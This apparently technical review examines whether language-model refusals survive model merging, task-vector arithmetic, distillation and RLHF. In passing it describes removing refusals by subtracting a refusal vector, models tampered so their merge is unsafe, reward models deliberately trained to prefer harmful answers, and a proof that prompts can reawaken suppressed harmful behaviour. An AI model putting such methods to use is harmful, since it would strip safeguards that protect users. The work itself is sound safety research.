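The two sides may be partly describing different things, because very different weight changes can have the same effect on activations. Suppose a layer's output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ drives refusal, and that medical prompts activate only x₁ and legal prompts only x₂. Raising w₁ then makes the model refuse harmful medical requests, and raising w₂ makes it refuse harmful legal ones. These weight changes are orthogonal, but both raise the same output. Arazzi and colleagues found something similar in a real model, where the weight corrections for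 different fields had little in common, but repairing an adapter moved activations along a single refusal direction, by 36.7 units on harmful prompts and 6.1 on harmless ones. So a safety direction can exist in the activations even if no single weight change produces it in every model.

### Repair compared with safety examples in the training data

A developer who controls the fine-tuning can prevent much of the loss by mixing safety examples into the data. Kim and colleagues compared one version of this approach, SafeInstr, with RESTA. The table gives average attack success and mathematics accuracy, both in percent. They used a harder mathematics test for the Llama 3 models than for the others.

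| Model | Attacks, ordinary fine-tuning | Attacks, safety examples | Attacks, RESTA | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, safety examples | Accuracy, RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 13.6 | 10.6 | 41.2 | 38.4 | 36.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.0 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 45.9 | 46.6 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 21.5 | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 14.0 | 10.6 |
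| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.6 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 57.9 |

Attacks succeeded less often with RESTA than with safety examples in four of the six models, though the difference was negligible in one, while safety examples gave higher accuracy in all six. Neither method was reliable. In Qwen and Gemma, attacks succeeded more often with safety examples than after ordinary fine-tuning, and RESTA lowered Gemma's accuracy by 12 points. The attack measure is also crude, since it counts any answer that doesn't begin with a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. WSR-Tune had a lower attack rate than safety examples in every model, with similar accuracy, so it is a better option than either for a developer who can still change the training run.

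Safety examples did much better in the experiments of Arazzi and colleagues, where the models initially had no refusals. In one comparison, safety examples cut attack success from 71.4% to 2.0%, while neural weight translation cut it to 10.5%. Both methods kept 87 to 88% of the adapters' knowledge by the similarity measure.

The work required depends mainly on whether the model has already been fine-tuned. Including safety examples in a planned fine-tuning run takes little extra compute, but adding them later means training again with access to the original data. At that point, interpolation needs only a search for λ. RESTA needs one short training run on harmful answers for each aligned model, and the resulting vector can be reused. Thakkar and colleagues' merges took three to four minutes on a single GPU.

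Unlike the other methods, neural weight translation takes a lot of compute. Translating one adapter for Qwen2.5 7B took 565 seconds, compared with 1,033 seconds to retrain it with a safety penalty, so the user saves less than eight minutes. The translator's publisher first has to train about 160 adapters for each base model. Training the 80 safe ones alone would take about 23 hours if each took 1,033 seconds. The method is worthwhile mainly for people who download adapters without the training data, because they cannot retrain them.

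## What goes wrong in merged and released models

Some companies merge models while building the assistants they release, and other people publish many merged models on sites such as Hugging Face. A company usually knows which models went into its merge and can train the result further. Someone who downloads a merged model may not know what went into it, and has to test whether it still refuses harmful requests.

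### Averaging and further training in released models

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta averaged snapshots from the end of pretraining to get the final base model, then applied several rounds of SFT and DPO. This averaging could not remove alignment because it came before alignment training. The snapshots came from one training run, so averaging them smoothed out training noise and did not combine separately aligned models.

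Averaging is much more central in Cohere's *Command A* (2025), which describes a model with 111 billion parameters. Cohere built it in five steps:

1. Use SFT to turn the base model into a general assistant.
2. Train six copies of this assistant with SFT, specializing in code, safety, mathematics, languages, answering from retrieved documents, and general work with long texts.
3. Average the six sets of weights.
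4. Train six new specialists from the average, this time with preference training or reinforcement learning, and average them too.
5. "Polish" the result with more SFT, then alternate between preference training on fixed answers and RLHF.

Cohere twice averaged a separately trained safety model with other models, but it trained the averaged model further before releasing it.

The merging weights add up to 1, and Cohere chose them by manual search. If the six specialists had equal weights, the average would keep one sixth of a change that only the safety specialist made, and all of a change that every specialist made. This may be one reason it helps to give the specialists some shared training data. Cohere added a little data from other fields to each specialist's training because some specialists were damaging the others' abilities in the merge. Even small differences in style or formatting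 could cause this damage, and Cohere concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than how good each one was.

Merged models scored on average 1.8% below the specialists, and most scores were within 2.5% of the best specialist's. A small average drop can include large drops on a few measurements. With 500 measurements, roughly the number Cohere used to guide the final model, the average drop would also be about 1.8% if 490 scores fell by 1% and ten fell by 40%.

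Cohere warns that merging specialist models does not guarantee alignment with human preferences, and reports that polishing did more than any other step to make its model respond safely and helpfully. In Cohere's own tests without a system prompt, the polished model gave safe answers to 89.7% of prompts about violence and hate and 61.2% of those about self-harm. Qwen2.5 72B scored almost the same, with 90.0% and 60.3%. Because Cohere's figures are for the model after polishing, they don't show how much of the safety training survived the merging.

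A more recent recipe, described in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), also ends with training. The developers of a self-hosted company assistant used reinforcement learning to train three specialists from one SFT model, for following instructions, calling software functions and general use. None was a safety model. Long training in a single field had made the specialists worse at general tasks, so none was suitable for release alone. The developers merged them in two stages by spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line, and finished with a short SFT run.

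### Beam's alternative to averaging

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes "merging" two experts without averaging their weights. Beam is an open model with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses about 23 billion for each token. Reflection AI trained one expert for reasoning and computer tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation, then taught a third model to imitate both by distillation. For each of the student's answers, one of the experts acts as teacher, and training reduces the gap between the two models' probabilities at every token:

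D_KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher) = Σ_v π_student(v) log( π_student(v) / π_teacher(v) )

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens matter, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If the teacher gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, the gap is 0.51. If the student gives it 0.8, the gap falls to 0.04.

With distillation, the developer can choose which expert a model learns from for each type of prompt. For Beam, the alignment expert was the teacher for all safety and conversation prompts, the other expert was the teacher for all code and mathematics prompts, and each supplied about half of the instruction-following answers. Weight averaging doesn't allow this choice, because the merged model uses the same averaged weights for every prompt.

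Combining the experts changed how the model handled both harmful and harmless requests. Reinforcement learning had raised the alignment expert's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% relative to its SFT version and cut its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Distilling the experts into a single student model then lowered refusals by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%. If these changes compound, the student refused about 3.5% more harmful requests than the SFT model and complied with about 1.6% fewer harmless ones. The released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over types of harm and conversation turns.

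Reflection AI also checked for what it calls split-braining, in which a student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on superficial features of the prompt. The student still reasoned well when the researchers hid hard problems inside conversational prompts. But while building these tests, they found that models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the alignment expert. Further training can therefore leave the experts' behaviors partly separate, though these tests covered reasoning and format, not refusals.

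### One unaligned ingredient

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) showed that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result.

Averaging makes this easy to understand. If a chat model has weights θ₀ + c, where c is its chat vector, and a specialist trained from the same base model has weights θ₀ + d, their average is

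θ₀ + ½c + ½d

The specialist has no refusals, so the merge gets only half of the chat vector, and halving the vector brought back many unsafe answers in Chinese-LLaMA. Thakkar and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the chat vector to their medical model at full strength. An unaligned ingredient therefore does the most damage when it replaces part of the safety training, as it does in any average whose weights add up to 1, especially if it was trained to comply with harmful requests, because its weight changes (d) then counteract the chat vector (c).

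### Merges that kept their refusals

Other merges have stayed safe, at least against plain requests. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on five ordinary tasks, including general instructions, mathematics and code, and merged them in all ten pairs. On average, the merged models complied with almost none of the plainly harmful requests from AdvBench.

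In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of assistants that different developers had trained from the same base model. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

| Model family | First assistant | Second assistant | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 25.0 | 21.9 | 24.0 |

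The merges were about as safe as the models they combined. The increase for Llama 3 was 6 to 11 harmful answers out of 520. Where Li and colleagues did not use fixed merge settings, they picked the ones that produced the most harmful answers. If they also did this for the merges in the table, most other settings would have looked no worse.

These results are compatible with Hammoud and colleagues' finding because the merges combine different components. In the earlier example, the token that begins a refusal starts 2 points behind the token that begins a harmful answer, and adding a full chat vector raises it by 3 points. We also assume here that the effects of weight changes are additive.

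- Averaging a chat model with an unaligned specialist raises the refusal token by 1.5 points. It is still half a point behind, so the merge complies.
- Averaging two separately aligned chat models raises it by 1.5 points for each, or 3 in total, so the merge refuses.
- If both ingredients are fine-tuned versions of one chat model, the ancestor already has the full 3 points. Suppose each fine-tuning run wears away 0.6. The average keeps 2.4 points and refuses. Adding both task vectors at full strength would leave only 1.8, and the merge would comply.

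Zhe and colleagues tested the last case. Merging fine-tuned versions of an aligned model usually shortens each task vector, which moves the weights back towards the aligned ancestor. Farn and colleagues repaired lost refusals in the same way. Merging would not have this advantage if the shared ancestor were a base model.

AdvBench is an easy test, though, and a model that refuses its requests may still comply with reworded versions. The low rates show that merging did not destroy ordinary refusals, but it may have weakened them.

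### Keeping refusal but losing recognition

A merged model can still refuse attacks while losing the ability to grade how harmful a request is. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model. They trained one on CARES, a medical dataset, to grade prompts on four levels of harm, and the other on WildJailbreak to refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. They then merged the two with equal weights by four methods. All figures in the table are percentages.

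| Model | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All four merged models kept most of the refusals but lost most of the grading ability. They graded fewer prompts correctly than the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they often refused or wrote ordinary text instead of giving a grade. The grading model's 0.8% refusal rate does not measure how often it helped attackers, because replying to an attack with a grade is neither a refusal nor help.

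The merges also refused 19 to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original Gemma. Someone who tested only resistance to attacks would have seen a large improvement but missed these additional refusals.

Choudhary and colleagues blame the difference in size between the two task vectors. The refusal model had about 262,000 training examples and the grading model about 9,000, and the refusal vector was four to five times as long in each layer. Because TIES favours larger changes, it chose the refusal vector's sign in 73.5% of the cases where the two vectors' signs differed. Conflicting directions don't seem to be the cause, since the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.011, although a low cosine cannot rule out interference.

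Vector length explains the plain average's results less well, because halving both vectors does not in itself favor the longer one. Grading may need more than half of its weight change to work, as refusals did in Chinese-LLaMA. Adding half of the grading vector to Gemma without the other vector would test this. SLERP gave nearly the same results as the plain average because the models' weights were so close to parallel that the software interpolated linearly instead.

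The researchers then retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, to match the grading model. The share of its weights that changed by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. The plain average and SLERP still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly, and TIES graded 0.4%. DARE with TIES improved to 20.0%, which is still below chance, but it refused only 29.2% of attacks, almost exactly the original Gemma's rate, so it had lost nearly all of what the refusal training added. Choudhary and colleagues read the rerun as support for their explanation. It does show that the size of the weight changes matters for DARE with TIES, but the other three merges still failed after the difference shrank.

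They also looked for damage in the models' attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The grading model needed 76 of the 104 heads in Gemma 3 1B. The merged models still depended on 49 to 65% of those 76, yet none could grade reliably. A component can remain in use after merging without still doing what it was trained to do, so checking which components are still used is a poor substitute for testing the ability.

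This result comes from one pair of tasks in one very small model, always merged with equal weights. Cohere found that large changes in the merging weights of its 111-billion-parameter model shifted scores in a field by only 2 to 3%. Cohere's specialist models also shared some training data, whereas the grading and refusal models had been trained for very different kinds of answer. The small-model result is best taken as a warning that a merge can lose abilities that require fine judgement while keeping cruder behaviour.

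### Moving an assistant back towards its base model

Merging an assistant with its own base model can correct the overconfidence that post-training often causes. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged base and instruct models at stepped values of λ, the instruct model's share of the merge. Most of their results used SLERP, but straight-line averaging gave similar ones. They measured overconfidence by calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is in its answers and how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident but right 40% of the time has an error of 0.5.

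The table shows part of the sweep for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. IFEval measures instruction following, and MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning. ToxiGen tests toxicity, and higher scores are safer. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, so lower scores are safer. Calibration error runs from 0 to 1, and the other scores are out of 100.

| λ | Gemma: IFEval | Gemma: MMLU-Pro | Gemma: calibration error | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: WMDP |
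|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 19.4 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 35.5 | 44.1 | 0.17 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 55.5 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 77.1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The Gemma merge halfway between the two models was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either, and its calibration error was half that of the instruct model. A developer who looked only at these two measures would probably choose a merge.

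The ToxiGen scores are a reason not to merge an aligned model back towards its base model. Moving Gemma a tenth of the way back lowered its IFEval score by 0.9 points and its ToxiGen score by 28.2 points. Qwen's ToxiGen score fell by 24.7 points at the same step. The merged model would still seem like a good assistant in ordinary use, so its users would have little warning of the change.

It is unclear how much of this drop reflects a real loss of safety. Gemma's ToxiGen score stayed at 43.2 or 43.3 from the base model to the halfway point, while its IFEval score more than doubled. Such a flat score suggests that the models responded to nearly every item in the same way, so the test may partly measure whether a model can do the task at all. Neither ToxiGen nor WMDP measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. The sweep is still a strong reason to test refusals before releasing such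 a merge, since even a small step towards the base model can evidently have a large effect.

Going past the instruct model (λ > 1) does not solve the problem. Raising λ from 1.1 to 2 cut a merged model's IFEval score from 75.4% to 10.3% and its accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 55.1% to 0.6%.

### Whether the base model is a safety floor

Hu and colleagues argue that these merges add no new risk because the base model is already public and any merge of the base and instruct models is at least as safe as the base model alone. They call the base model the "Safety Floor".

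The reported figures don't support a general guarantee that no merge can be less safe. All nine Qwen merges scored lower on ToxiGen than the base model, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma merges scored higher on hazardous knowledge than both the base and the instruct model, by up to 2.6 points over the base. These differences are in the less safe direction, though they are small and some may be noise.

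There is also no mathematical reason for the rule to hold. A merge's behaviour can fall outside the range of its two parents' behaviour even though its weights lie between theirs. For example, suppose a network's output is the product of two weights. Parents with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce 0, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), produces 0.25. Hu and colleagues' main finding is that merges can be more accurate than both parents, and the same could happen with dangerous knowledge.

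A single safety score also doesn't measure how useful a model is to someone who wants to cause harm. The base Gemma model follows few instructions, so it can give an unskilled user only limited help. The merge at λ = 0.9 follows instructions almost as well as the official assistant and scores 2.1 points higher than the base model on hazardous knowledge. If its refusals had also weakened, it could be more dangerous than the base model despite its higher ToxiGen score.

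The argument has some force in deciding whether to publish a merge. People determined to misuse an open model can already fine-tune away its refusals, so another merge of public weights may give them little that is new. Reflection AI used similar reasoning for Beam, comparing its risks with those of open models already available. But for a company that replaces its assistant with a merge, the right comparison is the instruct model its users were talking to before, and on ToxiGen every merge in the sweep was much worse than that model.

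### What a merge inherits

Averaging can dilute a fault that only one ingredient model has, but it keeps faults that all of them share. Zhe and colleagues found that merged models with a common pretrained ancestor can share its weaknesses even when every ingredient has had safety training. Combining five models from one family therefore gives much less protection than five independent safeguards would. Repairing the ancestor later does not fix existing merges, so someone has to remake them from repaired ingredients or repair each one separately.

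Developers may not know which models went into a merge. Nobody can work this out from the merged weights alone, because a weight of 1.2 could be the average of 1.0 and 1.4, or of 0.9 and 1.5. The problem grows when people merge models that are already merges. If a developer downloads an equal average of four models and averages it equally with a fifth, each of the four contributes an eighth of the final weights, but the developer may know only the name of the download.

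Missing records matter for safety because how much refusal training a merge keeps depends on which model each ingredient started from. Two medical models may have similar descriptions and test scores even though one started from a base model and the other from a chat model. Averaging the first with that chat model halves the chat vector, while averaging the second with it keeps all of it. A useful record would list each ingredient's starting model, later training and merging weight.

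Song and Zheng warn that the arithmetic that adds alignment can also recover an unaligned variant. Subtracting the whole chat vector from a chat model gives back the base model, which is a poor assistant. Subtracting a narrower vector that mainly represents refusals is more worrying, because it could leave most of the helpfulness in place. A published vector for restoring refusals could therefore help people remove them. Anyone deploying an open model also risks using a modified copy that lacks the original's known safeguards, even if it performs just as well on ordinary tasks.

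### Testing the parts and testing the whole

Safety tests of the original models cannot replace tests of the merged model. Choudhary and colleagues merged a model that graded well with one that refused well, but the merged model only refused and did not grade. Li and colleagues showed that someone can also tamper with models so that each passes its own safety tests but the merged model is unsafe.

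Anyone deploying a merged model should therefore test the exact model they deploy, after any polishing or repair, on both harmful requests and harmless ones that look risky. Comparing it with each source model shows what the merge has lost. To find out which source model is responsible, Cohere made "leave-one-out" merges, each omitting one specialist. For example, if refusals return when the coding specialist is left out, that specialist probably caused the loss.

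Such checks soon take far more work than the merge. With six specialists, there are seven models to test: the full merge and six versions that each leave one specialist out. If each model goes through 500 measurements, that produces 3,500 scores. Cohere found that merging was fast and took few resources, and that evaluation was the main bottleneck.

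## What each method can guarantee

Testing a model shows a developer how it behaved on the tested prompts. Users want guarantees about untested prompts, and how much anyone can guarantee depends on the kind of claim.

Anyone who adds λτ to a model can subtract it again to recover the old weights, apart from rounding, and with them the old behaviour on every prompt. SFT and RLHF can be reversed too if someone keeps a copy of the earlier weights. Being able to restore the old weights makes a bad change easy to undo, but it gives no information about how the changed model behaves. If someone trains the model after adding λτ, subtracting it no longer restores the original and produces another untested model.

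Tests can show that a model's failure rate is probably below some bound, such as 1.5%, on prompts of a certain kind. Testing every input is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. A proof can cover every input, but only for models that meet its assumptions. The proofs below concern either an idealised result of training or a model much simpler than an assistant.

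### What a low loss on demonstrations implies

A low enough SFT loss does limit harmful answers. Suppose every demonstration for some kind of harmful request is a refusal. The model's total probability of refusing is then at least the probability it gives to the demonstrated refusal. It follows that the average probability h of a harmful answer satisfies

h ≤ 1 − e^(−L)

where L is the average loss per answer on new requests of the same kind. If L is 0.02, at most 2% of the answers are harmful.

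Real losses are far too high for this bound to be useful. A model that gives each token of a 50-token refusal a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 5.3 on that answer, at which the bound allows up to 99.5% of answers to be harmful. Most of the loss probably comes from the many ways to word a refusal, but distinguishing other refusals from harmful answers requires generating answers and judging them.

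The bound also covers only requests like those in the training data, but training can change how a model answers other requests too. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on 1,000 pieces of harmful medical or financial advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to 1.2–8% of general questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Good behaviour can also fail to spread, as when refusals learned in English do not carry over to other languages, and the SFT loss measures neither effect.

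### The optimum that RLHF aims for

The RLHF objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, has an exact solution. With r, β and π_ref as before, training tries to

maximise E_(x∼D, y∼π) [ r(x, y) ] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Rafailov and colleagues derive the solution as a step towards the DPO loss. For a single prompt x, the argument is short:

1. Write the objective as one sum over answers: Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].
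2. Define a candidate solution, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The number Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) makes its probabilities add up to 1.
3. Rearrange the definition to get r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).
4. Put this into the sum from step 1. The terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum:

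π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

At its optimum, RLHF reweights the answers that the reference model could already give. Each weight is the exponential of a finite number, which is always greater than zero, so any answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. A language model gives every token some probability, so the probability of a harmful answer never reaches zero. Rules that exclude unlikely tokens during generation can block some answers, but they are not part of the training.

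The formula multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. If a safe and a harmful answer start at even odds, the safe one's reward is 2 points higher, and β is 0.5, the odds become e⁴, or about 55 to 1, in favor of the safe one. The harmful answer still has a probability of about 1.8%, so someone who asks the same question 40 times has a better than even chance of getting it at least once.

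The table gives the harmful answer's probability for other values of β and other starting points. In the last column, the reward model wrongly scores the harmful answer 2 points higher.

| β | Safe answer leads by 2, even start | Safe answer leads by 2, 99% harmful at start | Harmful answer leads by 2, even start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.9% | 97.3% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 93.1% | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 64.5% | 98.2% |
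| 0.25 | 0.03% | 3.2% | 99.97% |

A weaker penalty makes the model safer if the reward is right but more dangerous if the reward is wrong. The reference model also matters, because one that almost always complies still complies most of the time after perfect training with β at 0.5. Further rounds of RLHF can reduce the probability again if each starts from the previous round's model. A second round with the same gap and β reduces the 1.8% to 0.03%, but repeating the process never brings it to zero.

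Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every answer's reward on a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so only differences between rewards matter. A reward model therefore cannot mark all the likely answers to a prompt as unacceptable. It can only rank them, and the optimal policy divides the probability among the answers the reference model can produce.

Actual training does not reach this optimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest average reward any model can have at a given divergence from the reference model, then measures how close the usual methods come. Its safety experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Models trained with DPO, PPO and GRPO (another reinforcement learning algorithm) all fell well short of the limit.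 Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, came close to it, but needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt at the largest divergence.

The limit applies however a model was produced, including by weight arithmetic. No preference vector can gain more reward than π* at the same divergence from the same reference model. This guarantee about behaviour limits how good a model can be, but not how harmful it can be.

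### When the reward model prefers harm

Developers never have the true reward, only a model fitted to people's choices. If the fitted reward is the true reward plus an error e(x, y), the optimal policy under it gives each answer its ideal probability multiplied by exp(e(x, y)/β) and then rescaled. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to show that the damage can grow exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. They also prove that averaging several reward models, a common remedy, works if the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, with the remaining loss shrinking like 1/√n for n models. Errors that all the reward models share stay in the average, and reward models built from the same base model may well share some. The researchers did not test their results about reward errors in their experiments.

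The error can be large enough to reverse the reward. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two openly available 8-billion-parameter reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, medicine or finance, with the harmful answer deliberately marked as better. They tested the fine-tuned models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, written by a different model.

Before this training, neither reward model scored the harmful answer higher in any pair. Afterwards, the Llama-based model scored it higher in 86.0% of pairs from the other seven fields when trained on medicine, and in 97.3% when trained on finance. On pairs built from general questions, the figures were lower, at 16.9% and 36.9% respectively.

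Even a control version, trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs. The training had compressed its scores, shrinking the sound answer's average lead from 37 points to 3, so a much smaller scoring error could reverse the preference.

RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, would have given little indication of the problem. The overall score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after the financial training and to 78.5 after the medical training, but both versions still scored higher than the other, unmodified reward model (77.9). The safety score fell further, from 96.3 to 89.8 and 85.3 respectively, but neither score suggests that the model usually prefers harmful responses.

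The researchers chose the wrong labels on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often reward models go wrong by accident. They also did not train an assistant with the reversed models. The most direct risk is to developers who download a reward model that someone else has altered, because RLHF would then optimise for harm just as it normally optimises for helpfulness. Weight arithmetic has the same problem if the chat vector comes from an assistant trained with such a reward model. SFT avoids it unless a faulty reward model was used to select the demonstrations.

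### Prompts that bring back a suppressed behaviour

If training leaves a harmful behaviour with a tiny probability, a prompt may be able to raise it again. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions such a prompt always exists. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

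P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. The proof has three main assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- Every sentence has a score for the behaviour between −1 and 1, and the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt.
- The two components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence is on average more likely under P₋ than under P₊, by at least d in the logarithm. (The paper calls this β, which here already stands for the RLHF penalty.)

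Each sentence typical of P₋ is evidence for the ill-behaved component, and the model's predictions shift accordingly. After a prompt s, the odds of P₋ to P₊ are

α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

and every sentence multiplies them by about e^d. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt with a length of

(1/d) · ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. If α is one in a million, d is 2 and ε is 0.1, this comes to nine sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds fewer than four sentences, and so does choosing the best of 1,000 answers. A fixed system prompt that encourages good behaviour also helps only to a limited extent, because the attacker can overcome it with an attack whose length grows in proportion to the system prompt.

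Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. They had no access to a real P₋, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable and prompted the chat model with the copy's sentences. The chat model's own answers became disagreeable after roughly three sentences, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The estimated d was about five times higher in the chat model than in the base model. They suggest, as an open conjecture, that RLHF may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger with the right prompt.

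Wolf and colleagues' proof assumes that a model's distribution splits into a good part and a bad part, and that the bad part stays bad after every prompt and never comes to resemble the good part. Any distribution can be split in two, but a model that can produce a harmful sentence does not necessarily contain a bad part that meets these conditions. The RLHF optimum keeps every answer possible, but this is weaker than what the proof assumes, so it does not imply the result. Wolf and colleagues leave it to later work to find out how well real models fit the mixture.

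The theorem also proves that a prompt exists without giving an attacker a sure way to find it, though the experiment with the disagreeable copy suggests that a substitute for P₋ can be good enough. It covers the score of the next sentence, but serious harm may require a long and accurate answer. Finally, it applies to a model with fixed weights on its own, not to one with a filter that blocks suspicious prompts or checks answers before release. Wolf and colleagues conclude that developers need ways to control a model while it runs.

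The theorem's assumptions don't involve how a model was trained, so the theorem applies to any model with such a mixture of behaviours, whether it comes from SFT, RLHF or adding a chat vector.

### A proof for task vectors in a small transformer

The first-order account explains why small weight changes roughly add, but it does not prove that the resulting model is accurate. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives such a proof for a simplified transformer (the network design behind most language models). The model has one single-head attention layer followed by a small two-layer network. Each task is a yes-or-no question about a list of tokens and has a pattern μ. The right answer is "yes" if more tokens match μ than its opposite, −μ, and "no" if fewer do. Other tokens don't affect the answer.

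The relation between two tasks is the dot product of their patterns, ρ = μ₁ᵀμ₂, which runs from −1 to 1. Tasks are unrelated at 0, aligned above 0 and contradictory below 0. Li and colleagues add the first task vector in full and the second with a coefficient λ:

θ_new = θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂

For unrelated or aligned tasks, they prove that the new model has a low average error on both tasks if

λ ≥ 1 − ρ + b

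where b is a small positive number that depends on the training. Unrelated tasks need slightly more than the full second vector. If ρ is 0.6, a coefficient a little over 0.4 is enough, because the first vector already does part of the second task's work. The error bound for the first task also grows with |λ|·b, so λ cannot be arbitrarily large. For contradictory tasks, no coefficient gives a low error on both.

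The results reverse for subtraction. A λ of zero or less removes an unrelated second task and preserves the first. A contradictory task can also be removed with a negative λ, as long as its magnitude is not too large. A closely aligned task cannot be removed in this setting without harming the first, since both depend on nearly the same pattern.

The third result concerns a new task that nobody trained on. Let γᵢ be the dot product of its pattern with that of trained task i, and let the trained tasks be unrelated to one another. Adding the vectors with coefficients λᵢ gives a low error on the new task if, for some c between 0 and 1,

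Σᵢ λᵢγᵢ ≥ 1 + c, Σᵢ λᵢγᵢ² ≥ 1 + c, and |λᵢ|·b ≤ c for every i

With a single trained task, γ = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the second condition is stricter than the first and requires the coefficient λ to be at least 1.72. The third condition then requires b to be at most 0.058. The less the new task resembles the old one, the larger λ has to be and the less room there is for error.

Experiments on larger models followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues trained an image model to tell odd from even digits and used the digits' colours to make pairs of tasks agree or conflict. With the best coefficient for each pair, adding two vectors lowered accuracy by 3.1 and 5.7 percentage points on unrelated tasks, and by 16.7 and 33.7 points on contradictory ones. They also took a language model with 1.3 billion parameters that had learned three novels and subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter book.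 The model's overlap with the original text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. The order fits the theory, but 15% is a substantial loss for a book the edit was not meant to affect.

The theorem does not guarantee how a deployed assistant will behave. An assistant has dozens of layers and writes open-ended text, and whether a request is harmful does not depend on which kind of token is in the majority. The proof leaves several constants unspecified, so nobody can use it to calculate a safe λ for Llama or Qwen. The theorem also covers only adding vectors to the model they were trained from, whereas people often add chat vectors to a model that has been trained further. Finally, it covers average error on random inputs from each task, so there could still be rare failures that an attacker could seek out.

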